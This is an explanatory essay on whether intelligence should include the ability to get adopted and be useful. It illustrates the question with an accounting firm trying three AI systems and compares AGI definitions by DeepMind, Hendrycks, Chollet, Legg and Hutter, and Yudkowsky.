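# Should "intelligence" include the ability to get adopted and be useful in the world?

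## What the question asks

People mostly use the word "intelligence" for an ability to understand, learn and solve problems. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether it should also include the ability to get adopted and be useful in the world. They ask because AI systems score very highly on tests of separate tasks, yet organisations adopt them unevenly and the measured benefits look small compared with the scores. Some conclude that the usual definition of intelligence was too narrow. Others answer that this confuses intelligence with power, which is the capacity to bring about outcomes, including any capacity that comes from office, money, trust and legitimacy. Another objection is that it mistakes the slow pace of institutions for a lack of intelligence.

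### A firm with three AI systems

Suppose a small accounting firm does the monthly books for local businesses and tries out three AI systems.

The first, the "test-passer", has a near-perfect score on a bookkeeping test that gave it a ledger, bank statements and a folder of invoices to match up and correct. The firm assigns it to a restaurant's accounts, but nine supplier invoices are missing. The fish supplier has some of them, and the rest are in an inbox that the owner's brother manages. The test-passer uses the invoices in the folder and estimates the rest without trying to get them, so the accounts it hands over are tidy but wrong.

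The "uninsured system" does the whole job. It notices the hole, writes to the fish supplier, gets the owner to ring her brother, and closes the month correctly. Then the firm's insurer forbids using AI on client accounts, and the partners go back to doing the restaurant's books by hand.

The "popular system" is open on every desk all day. Staff ask it to draft emails and explain tax rules, then check its answers and rewrite half of them. At the end of the quarter, timesheets show no change in hours per client, and the accounts are no better.

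Four terms distinguish these outcomes. *Task capability* is how well a system does a task when someone gives it the task, the materials and the standard of success. *Practical effectiveness* is how well it gets results in real settings, where it also has to find the problem, gather the context and work with others. *Uptake* is the adoption and use of a system by people or organisations. *Usefulness* is the benefit the user gets from using it, which can be large or small whatever the uptake.

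| | Task capability | Practical effectiveness | Uptake | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-passer | High | Low | A trial | Less than none (someone must redo the books) |
| Uninsured system | High | High | None since the ban | Real in the trial month, none since |
| Popular system | Unknown | Unknown | High | About none |

The two "unknowns" matter because the timesheets don't show whether the popular system is excellent but the staff are giving it the wrong jobs, or whether it is mediocre but pleasant to use. The uninsured system became useless even though nothing about the system had changed.

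### How close the case is to real bookkeeping

The test in the story is what AI researchers call a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for this kind of work. Accountants helped make up ten companies, each frozen at the end of a month, and wrote 160 tasks about them. For each task, the AI system gets a short request and access to the company's files, and has to find the relevant ones itself (seven or eight on average). Another AI model then marks the answer against yes-or-no criteria that the accountants wrote in advance, about 14 per task.

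The best system met 56.4% of the criteria. The researchers ran every task eight times to measure reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly changed. No system got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight tries. These figures are low partly because the researchers picked material on which three leading models had already done badly. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, reports a best score of 71.5% in a newer edition, *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. That edition has 100 tasks and averages over a different number of runs, so the rise is not a clean measure of progress. Mercor still concludes that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools) can't reliably close the books.

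So a near-perfect score on a test this realistic is still hypothetical. Models have come much closer on the older kind of test. Benchek and colleagues note that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, averaged 85.1% across four professional exams for accountants, auditors and tax agents.

A problem like the restaurant's missing invoices couldn't come up in APEX-Accounting. Its designers checked that the supplied files are enough to solve every task, and they excluded tasks that need a human along the way. They acknowledge that this leaves out a judgment accountants make all the time, about when to stop and ask somebody instead of guessing. When they classified 74 failures by the three best models, reasoning errors made up 59 to 79% of each model's total, and failures to gather information made up a much smaller share. That smaller share is weak evidence that the models would chase missing documents,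 because the files they were given already contained everything they needed.

Newer tests get closer. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a case in which card payments are off by $42.50 and the settlement records and fee details that might explain the difference are missing. The agent has to identify the evidence needed to settle the books, with some help from a memo that already lists gaps. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) plant contradictions in about a third of the document bundles. The right answer for those bundles is to flag the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. Both cases test whether a system notices a problem. Getting a busy fish supplier to send a copy is a further step that depends on another person.

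The insurer's ban also has a real, though looser, counterpart. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced for several products, including errors-and-omissions policies, which protect professionals against claims over faulty work. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May explain that a policy with this kind of clause covers no claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI. The firm can still use the system at its own risk, so whether the clause amounts to a ban depends on how much risk the partners will bear. Insurers do not all take the same approach. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to settle for a special policy.

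The popular system has the least evidence behind it. Research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie suggests the opposite, since accountants who used generative AI could support more clients and close the books faster, as Murray (2025) reported for Stanford's business school. The popular system shows that heavy use without benefit is possible, but it doesn't represent the profession.

### Two readings

"Should intelligence include the ability to get adopted?" can be read in two ways. It can be about an agent's skill at getting itself or its work adopted, or only about whether adoption happens.

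Suppose the insurer drops its ban one Monday, and the uninsured system goes back to work on the restaurant's books with its code unchanged. If only skill counts as intelligence, the system is as intelligent as it was before. If uptake counts too, it became more intelligent that Monday. That sounds wrong to most people, although someone who accepts it could reply that "intelligence" then describes the system together with its setting.

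Suppose instead that the ban stays and the partners tell the system about it. The system reads the policy and works out what worries the insurer. It proposes that a partner sign off each set of accounts, starts keeping a log of its decisions, and finds the firm a specialist insurer that examines AI systems before covering them. (One such insurer, Armilla, tests models for vulnerabilities and looks at how the client manages its risks before it commits, according to Newsmax.) The system would be showing skill at gaining uptake, and it would have shown just as much skill if the attempt failed, say because the specialist charged too much for a small firm.

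A system can also be widely adopted without being good at getting adopted. The popular system may be on every desk because a software supplier bundled it with a program the firm already paid for. In that case, the supplier's skill led to the adoption, rather than any skill of the system's.

"Being useful" can similarly mean either the ability to produce a benefit, which is close to practical effectiveness, or the benefit that somebody actually gets.

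Much of the disagreement comes from switching between the two readings. Someone who wants to widen the meaning of "intelligence" might argue that clever people learn how to persuade their colleagues, that this skill is part of what makes them clever, and that AI systems must lack a part of intelligence because they sit unused in many firms. This argument starts from a skill, but its evidence is only that the systems are unused. The conclusion follows only if they are unused because they lack the skill, and in the case of the uninsured system, the insurer is enough to explain the lack of use.

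Opponents can make the reverse mistake of dismissing the skill of getting adopted because adoption itself is not a part of intelligence. A brilliant mathematician whom every university refuses to hire because she is a woman is no less brilliant for it. Her case is a good reply to anyone who counts adoption itself. But she may have been very good at winning people over or hopeless at it, and her exclusion doesn't show which, or whether that skill should count as part of her intelligence.

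### Why the question became pressing

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models keep getting more impressive as fast as people with "short timelines" predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". People with short timelines expect human-level AI within a few years.

Later models illustrate the "impressive" half. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a page comparing many results, gives a best score of 96.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 100% on a mathematics competition for strong school pupils. On 1,749 legal tasks, where the system has to deliver a finished memo or a marked-up contract, the best score is 27.4%. The contrast isn't uniform, since the best system reaches 84.2% on another set of long tasks from banking, law and consulting. Mercor also sells training data to AI developers,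 so it has some commercial interest in tests that show room for improvement. All of these scores, including the legal ones, measure task capability rather than what Patel meant by "useful", because somebody has set the task and fixed the standard of success.

Patel was thinking largely of money. He argued that if AI systems could really do what knowledge workers do, companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for them, and they were paying nowhere near that. Revenue is a record of uptake. In the bookkeeping case, the popular system would bring in some revenue and the uninsured system would bring in none. Yet Patel drew a conclusion about ability. He concluded from the missing trillions that "my previous definition of AGI was too narrow". He justified this step from uptake to ability by arguing that slow diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and society over time) is an excuse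 for capabilities the models lack.

His conclusion, like much of this dispute, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The term is attractive partly because it seems to name a definite endpoint. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so that even a single cell has a little of it and there is no day on which machines become intelligent. But people can expect AGI by 2030 or by 2050, and money and reputations depend on the date.

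The term also brings human work into the definition, which raises the question of usefulness. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes a typical wording from Google DeepMind, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Patel's working definition is AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The test-passer's score counts towards DeepMind's standard but does little to meet Patel's, since a bookkeeper's job also includes tasks like chasing invoices. The uninsured system does well on both if "can" means what the system is able to do, whether or not an employer has let it automate anything.

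Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human-level" is a vague standard that has shifted before. People considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then decided that it had not been enough. They also point out that general intelligence need not follow the human pattern. A person could therefore agree with Patel that a system must do usable work to count as AGI, if AGI means a replacement for a worker, and still deny that it must do so to count as intelligent.

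There are three positions on this question. The first is that intelligence is cognitive ability, and that adoption is separate and also depends on many other things. The second is that intelligence includes the skill of getting accepted and used, because an agent that lives among others needs that skill to get most things done. The third is that a system's intelligence is measured by its economic success, meaning the work it actually takes over and the money it earns.

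## First position: intelligence is cognitive ability, and uptake is left out

When the insurer banned AI from client accounts, the uninsured system lost its only job, but its ability didn't change. People who hold the first position want a definition of intelligence by which the system is as intelligent after the ban as it was before.

### Why ability rather than use

The most explicit version comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and proposes grading systems on two scales instead of setting a single threshold. The first scale is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches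 the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

The other scale is generality, the range of tasks on which the system performs that well. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, counts as superhuman but narrow. The September 2023 version of ChatGPT counted as general but only "emerging", because it was competent at short essays and simple code but worse at most other things. A "competent AGI" would have to reach the median on most cognitive tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this still treats generality as all or nothing, and proposed five grades of it.

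Morris and colleagues also set out six principles for any definition of AGI, including "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". A system qualifies once it has shown that it can do the required tasks at the required level, whether or not anyone puts it to work. Their main reason is that requiring deployment would bring in non-technical obstacles, such as laws, social attitudes, and worries about ethics or safety. A system could be capable of economically important work and, like the uninsured system, never get to do it.

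They also have a practical reason for leaving uptake out. They lean towards testing for some dangerous skills, such as deceiving and persuading people, and a laboratory can do that in a closed environment as long as the definition doesn't require release first. People might also build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone, so the framework has a separate scale for autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works unsupervised.

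A footnote on self-driving cars suggests a further argument, though Morris and colleagues don't develop it. They suspect that cars will have to drive better than every human before the public accepts them as safe. People are much more forgiving of a program that recommends recipes. If the public demands superhuman performance in one job but accepts mediocre performance in another, acceptance is a poor measure of ability.

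Leaving uptake out of the definition still allows practical effectiveness to count. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, as "expert" because it made better pictures than most people can draw. The paper adds that in practice it might only be "competent", since most users couldn't write the prompts that got the best out of it, and concludes that benchmarks should measure deployed performance rather than idealized performance. This is compatible with leaving uptake out, because a laboratory can measure part of a system's practical effectiveness before selling it, by inviting fifty ordinary users to try it for an afternoon.

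### Which abilities count

"Most cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which tasks, and Morris and colleagues don't propose a benchmark. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a list. It defines AGI as AI with at least the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

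*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that the theory has three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. A standard list has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten domains out of the rest.

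| Domain (10 points each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and reordering it | 2 | 4 |
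| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what someone explained yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total is a plain sum of the points, and 100 means AGI. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind some examples) is worth 4 of the 10 points, and planning is worth 1. There is no fixed dataset, but the paper describes the tasks, so anyone can try them on a system and judge the results by hand. *A minimal dynamical model* still takes its machine scores from this table, but the scores are for models from 2023 and 2025.

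Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the weights are a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism at more length, arguing that the psychological theory determines the domains but not how to adapt human tests to machines or add up the results. The sum can also mislead, because a system with 90 points and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole profile.

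A newer framework from Google DeepMind, co-written by Morris, is built around such a profile. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten "faculties", including learning, attention and social cognition. They want to give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report what share of the people each system beats on each faculty. They also want to test systems in the workflows where people will use them, but they treat those tests as a complement to the cognitive ones.

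Hendrycks and colleagues exclude economic value, just as Morris and colleagues exclude deployment. They point out that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent, and add that their score doesn't directly predict automation or diffusion. The popular system would therefore get no points for being on every desk in the accounting firm, or for any money it made for its maker.

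### Skill, or the ability to acquire it

Another version of the first position would discount many of GPT-5's points. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is the process of acquiring new skills, and that skill at a task is only a product of it. A machine can have a skill without having this process.

Chollet's main example is chess. In the 1970s, researchers expected that a machine would need planning, learning and flexible reasoning to play chess well, because people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without those general abilities, and it couldn't do anything but play chess. Its developers had put their own understanding into the program. Chollet calls this built-in knowledge "priors", and he thinks a hand-written solution shows the engineer's intelligence rather than the program's.

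Developers can also raise a program's skill by giving it more data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen with the right response, and handles a new one by looking up the closest match. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, even though it barely generalizes. His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top professionals. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

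Chollet measures how efficiently a system turns its priors and experience into new skill. His measure has four ingredients. The scope is the set of tasks considered, each weighted by how much people care about it. Priors are the part of a task's solution that the system already has when it starts. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with similar priors and get similar experience on tasks they didn't know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

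He defines generalization difficulty using the length of computer programs. The shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice examples may need more code to do well enough on the test. The difficulty is the length of that extra code divided by the length of the finished program, so it runs from 0 to 1. For example, a system learning to label points on a line might see in practice that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" is short and fits both examples. But if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right.

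The accounting firm's partners therefore can't conclude much from a near-perfect test score until they know how the system got it. If the system needed a million sets of restaurant accounts and a trainee reached the same standard in three months, Chollet would probably rate the trainee as more intelligent. He also argues that AI tests should skip abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points, so roughly half its score could be skill that developers can produce through extensive training. The jump from 0 to 7 in reasoning is harder to explain that way, but developers can train on puzzles too, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions.

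Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, takes the sensible middle position that the everyday notion of intelligence is probably too broad to reduce to efficient learning, but that learning efficiently is surely a sign of intelligence.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, keep the emphasis on learning but drop generality. They don't believe humans are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him easily, and people consider him good only because other people are so much worse. They prefer to aim for AI that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that humans do, and can also handle tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new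 tasks.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues, who report this reply, answer that nobody has enough of those, so people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. They object that a definition based on performance needs an ever-growing set of tests. But measuring how fast a system adapts, as they propose, also requires somebody to choose the new tasks and decide which ones are "important".

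That word indirectly brings usefulness into the definition. Chollet does something similar when he weights tasks by how much people care about them, and Morris and colleagues want tests built from tasks that people value. None of this commits them to counting uptake as part of intelligence. A researcher may choose to test bookkeeping because businesses need it, but a system doesn't get better at bookkeeping when more businesses buy it. Goldfeder and colleagues do mention competition, predicting that people will neglect systems that are too expensive or unreliable in favour of ones that fit the job better.

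### Why one word covers many abilities

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence to strength. His comparison offers a reason to use a single name for intelligence even if it consists of ten domains, or a different ten faculties. It also helps with the question of why getting adopted couldn't be an eleventh entry on the list.

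When people say that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, they mean he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and a grip test. One word can cover all of these because people who are better at one are usually better at the others. The word stops working for close comparisons, such as Tyson against Arnold Schwarzenegger, where one might box better and the other lift more. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped in a fight, "strength" would be a useless concept.

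Alexander argues that mental abilities correlate about as strongly as physical ones. He gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands (1 would be a perfect correlation). He thinks the pattern extends to machines, since GPT-4 beats GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. The table above fits this loosely, since GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains and the same in the other three. But those are only two models from one company, and a system with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories is more uneven in its mental abilities than any strong man is in his physical ones.

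On this view, an eleventh entry should at least correlate with the other ten. Uptake may well do that, since better systems probably find more users on the whole. But correlation can't be enough. Being picked for the rugby team correlates with strength, but the selectors' decision isn't a kind of strength. The entries also have to be things the person or system can do. That requirement excludes uptake, but not the skill of gaining it. If systems that reason well also tend to be good at winning people over, Alexander's approach gives no reason to leave that skill out.

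### What a list of tasks leaves out

The partners at the accounting firm could make the more awkward complaint that a new bookkeeper might do well in all ten of the Hendrycks domains on the day of the test and still be a bad hire. She might wait to be told what to do, never learn how this restaurant works, and annoy the fish supplier. If "intelligence" leaves out deciding what to do, learning on the job and dealing with people, it seems to leave out much of what makes someone clever at work.

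Learning on the job is the easiest of these to add, because the definitions mostly include it already. Chollet's measure is entirely about learning, and Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. Hendrycks and colleagues give a tenth of the total score to storing new memories. One of their sample tasks, formatting the balance sheet to match a new standard that someone discussed earlier in the week, could come from the firm. GPT-5 scored zero in that domain. They say this "amnesia" limits how useful the models are, since users have to supply the context again every time. A weakness that a purely cognitive definition can already measure would therefore explain some of the missing revenue that moved Patel.

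The ability to decide what to do is harder to classify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the Hendrycks definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies. Suppose a partner asks the test-passer, "Is anything missing from this folder?", and it immediately lists all nine invoices. If prompted performance is enough, the test-passer had the ability all along. If not, it lacks something that the uninsured system has.

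Morris and colleagues take the second side, because they count knowing when to ask a human for help among the prerequisites for generality. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, including how willing it is to take risks. On their scheme, a system that could spot the gap but usually presses on might have sound abilities and a bad tendency. A defender of the first position can accept either answer, and neither depends on whether anybody has adopted the system.

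A defender of this position can also count noticing what an assignment requires as part of intelligence, but leave out choosing one's own goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) asks whether AGI has to be "agentic" at all, and describes proposals for safer systems that would explain and predict things without acting on the world. Such a system might understand the restaurant's finances better than anyone and never write to a supplier, but most people would still call it intelligent. Chollet, too, declines to model why a system pursues its goal. A system that only answers questions fits less well with definitions of intelligence as achieving goals, which the second position draws on.

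The boundary between cognitive ability and uptake is hardest to draw when it comes to dealing with people. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social ability across several domains, with cognitive empathy under common sense and the reading of faces under vision. Working out what other people know is worth 2 points under reasoning. In their sample question, Mary carries a can of Pringles to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. GPT-5 got both points. Working out that Mary can't see inside the can is very different from persuading a busy fish supplier to find an invoice.

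Burnell and colleagues go further and include social cognition among their ten faculties, including the ability to respond appropriately in social situations. Morris and colleagues want tests of interpersonal intelligence and lean towards testing persuasion too. A defender who counts these abilities as intelligence has already included much of the skill of gaining uptake. The uninsured system, for example, used comprehension, social understanding, planning and persuasion when it drew up its proposal to meet the insurer's worries.

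None of that depends on the insurer saying yes. A researcher could show fifty underwriters the system's proposal alongside proposals from human brokers, with the same price and track record, and count how many underwriters each one persuades. The firm's own insurer could still reject the proposal without changing the system's score. Some underwriters might reject anything written by an AI, so the researcher would have to hide who wrote each proposal. This would make the test fairer but less like the conditions the system has to work in. A defender of this position can reply that the prejudice lies with the underwriters, as it lay with the universities that turned away the mathematician.

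The reasons Morris and colleagues give for their principle support ignoring whether deployment happens, but not ignoring skill at bringing it about. A strict defender can still decline to list that skill separately, on the grounds that it is just reasoning and social understanding applied to a particular end. A more generous defender can add it without counting uptake itself.

The generous version is short of evidence. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor its own thinking). They also say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. So a defender who answers the partners by citing these abilities is relying on the part of the profile with the fewest good measurements, while the near-perfect scores that started the argument come from exams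 in science and mathematics.

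## Second position: intelligence includes the skill of winning acceptance and use

Under the second position, intelligence has to include the skill of winning people over, which is optional under the first. People who hold the second position define intelligence by what it lets an agent get done, and an agent that lives among people gets very little done without their cooperation. For example, a bookkeeper who can't get the fish supplier to send an invoice can't close the month's accounts, however well she reasons.

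### Achieving goals in a wide range of environments

This position usually rests on a definition from computer science. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took ten definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. They found an individual dealing with something outside itself, some idea of success, and an emphasis on adapting to situations that nobody could fully anticipate. Their summary is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (Legg later co-wrote "Levels of AGI", so the first two positions are not rival camps.)

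This definition counts any ability that helps an agent succeed, including abilities that humans don't have, rather than listing specific ones. Reasoning, planning and memory count for this reason, and so does persuasion if it helps the agent reach its goals.

Legg and Hutter turn their sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
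- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some agreed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
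- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's intelligence, its rewards in all the environments multiplied by their weights and added up.

Nobody can calculate $K$ exactly, so the formula is a definition and any practical test could only approximate it.

An environment can contain people. In the restaurant's case, the agent's actions are the emails it sends, its observations are the replies, and it receives its reward when the month closes correctly. The fish supplier, the owner and her brother are all part of $\mu$. Legg and Hutter likewise count culture as part of the agent's environment when they discuss a psychologist's definition of intelligence as the abilities required for "survival and advancement within a particular culture". A computer would have to be able to simulate the people in principle,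 but Legg and Hutter see no evidence that anything in physics can't be simulated.

The definition therefore covers skill at getting adopted, but not adoption itself. The insurer's ban doesn't change the uninsured system's $\Upsilon$, because that score already sums over both environments where an insurer forbids AI and ones where it doesn't.

Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from luck. They imagine someone who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. If you answer yes, you get the note, and if you answer no, the questioner keeps it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player answers yes every time. But the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot if the answer to the thirteenth is yes. A dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might answer no and live. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because it was most likely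 to succeed given what the player knew.

The definition gives less support to including usefulness, the other half of the title question. If the reward depends only on whether the partners are satisfied, a system that forges nine convincing invoices gets the same reward as one that obtains the real ones. Benefit to others counts only in environments that reward the agent for it.

### The weight of environments with people in them

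The weights are a problem for anyone using this formula to defend the second position. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A program for that game is very short, while one for a restaurant with a distracted owner and a busy supplier is very long. If the restaurant program is just 1,000 bits longer, about the length of a text message, the restaurant's weight is smaller than the coin game's by a factor of roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros. Since the total reward in any environment is at most 1, even perfect bookkeeping would add next to nothing to the agent's score.

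Legg and Hutter accept that short programs contribute by far the most to the sum, and they like some of the results. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess, its only skill, carries little weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher. But they wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. On this formula, a person's skill at dealing with other people might add very little to their score.

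They chose these weights because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but the correct answer on intelligence tests is 10. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations, so they give simple environments more weight.

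A supporter of the formula could answer that short programs can produce complicated things. Perhaps a few pages of physics would generate a universe with fish suppliers in it. But the program would also need bits to pick out this restaurant in that universe.

The weights also depend on the reference machine. A program written for one machine will run on another if you add a translator, so changing the machine changes $K$ by no more than the length of the translator. But even ten extra bits cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

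Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if someone picks the machine badly or maliciously. They start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine. They then invent a trap in which an agent that opens with AIXI's first action never gets any reward, while an agent that opens with any other action gets full reward forever. On a suitably chosen second machine, the trap's program is so short that the trap carries 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that opens differently scores at least 0.99. With a similar trap that punishes any departure from a fixed routine, they can bring an agent that does nothing as close to the highest possible score as they like.

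Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they couldn't say what a natural one would be. An earlier attempt to rank machines by how easily they imitate each other had no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from a trusted one, but then somebody has to choose the trusted one. A person who wants clients and suppliers to matter could pick a machine on which these have short descriptions, an opponent could pick a different machine, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two.

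One can keep the one-sentence definition of intelligence and drop the weights on environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a practical reason for caring more about some environments than others. Agents that start with substantial knowledge about Earth do better here than AIXI would, and nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Google's self-driving system would drive better, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. That weakness seems minor for people who have to live and work on Earth.

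### Two systems in three environments

Suppose the accounting firm compares two more systems, X and Y, in three environments. The first is a bookkeeping test. The second is ordinary work, with a partner supervising. In the third, the system has to find a client and win their trust. Its score there is an average over many possible clients, so that one lucky meeting doesn't decide it.

| | Test | Supervised work | Finding a client and winning trust | Average with equal weights |
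|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 95 | 60 | 10 | 55 |
| System Y | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

X leads by 95 to 80 on the test alone, but Y leads by 70 to 55 with equal weights. If the firm counts the test and the supervised work equally and ignores the client, X leads by only 77.5 to 75.

X's lead is so small that Y overtakes it once the third environment, finding a client, gets more than about 5% of the total weight, assuming the other two share the rest equally. Legg and Hutter's weights could easily keep it below that. If the first two environments are equally complex and the third takes only four more bits to describe, its share is 3% and X wins.

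The partners could agree on all six scores and still disagree about which system is more intelligent, because they disagree about which environments should count and how much. A partner who needs someone to work through a stack of ledgers has good reason to care about the first two columns, while one who hopes to open a branch that the system will run has good reason to care about the third. The definition doesn't settle this, since it requires only that the range of environments be wide. But that requirement does mean X's supporters can't count only the test and still claim to be using Legg and Hutter's idea, because they would be rewarding a specialist, much as a chess club would reward Deep Blue.

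### Charisma and the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2007 that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who would be helpless outside a university. They then say that professional success takes more than intelligence, but he points out that charisma comes from the brain too. His own model of intelligence is a human being. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, yet humans went on to make steel and vaccines and walk on the Moon. They also invented money, which works because they keep believing in it.

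*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the point about kidneys. The two use "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" to mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including whatever lets an orator move a crowd to tears, not just book smarts.

This would make the uninsured system's approach to the insurer part of its intelligence, along with its arithmetic. But one reader of the 2007 essay asked whether everything that takes place in the brain is intelligence. That criterion would include stage fright. The comparison with mice is a better criterion because it excludes breathing and hunger, but it still admits a good singing voice and a soldier's aim with a rifle, which the website explicitly includes. Someone worried about what a machine might one day do has good reason to consider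 all of its abilities, but that doesn't show that they are all one ability. Psychologists disagree about whether even practical intelligence is separate from the kind that standard tests measure.

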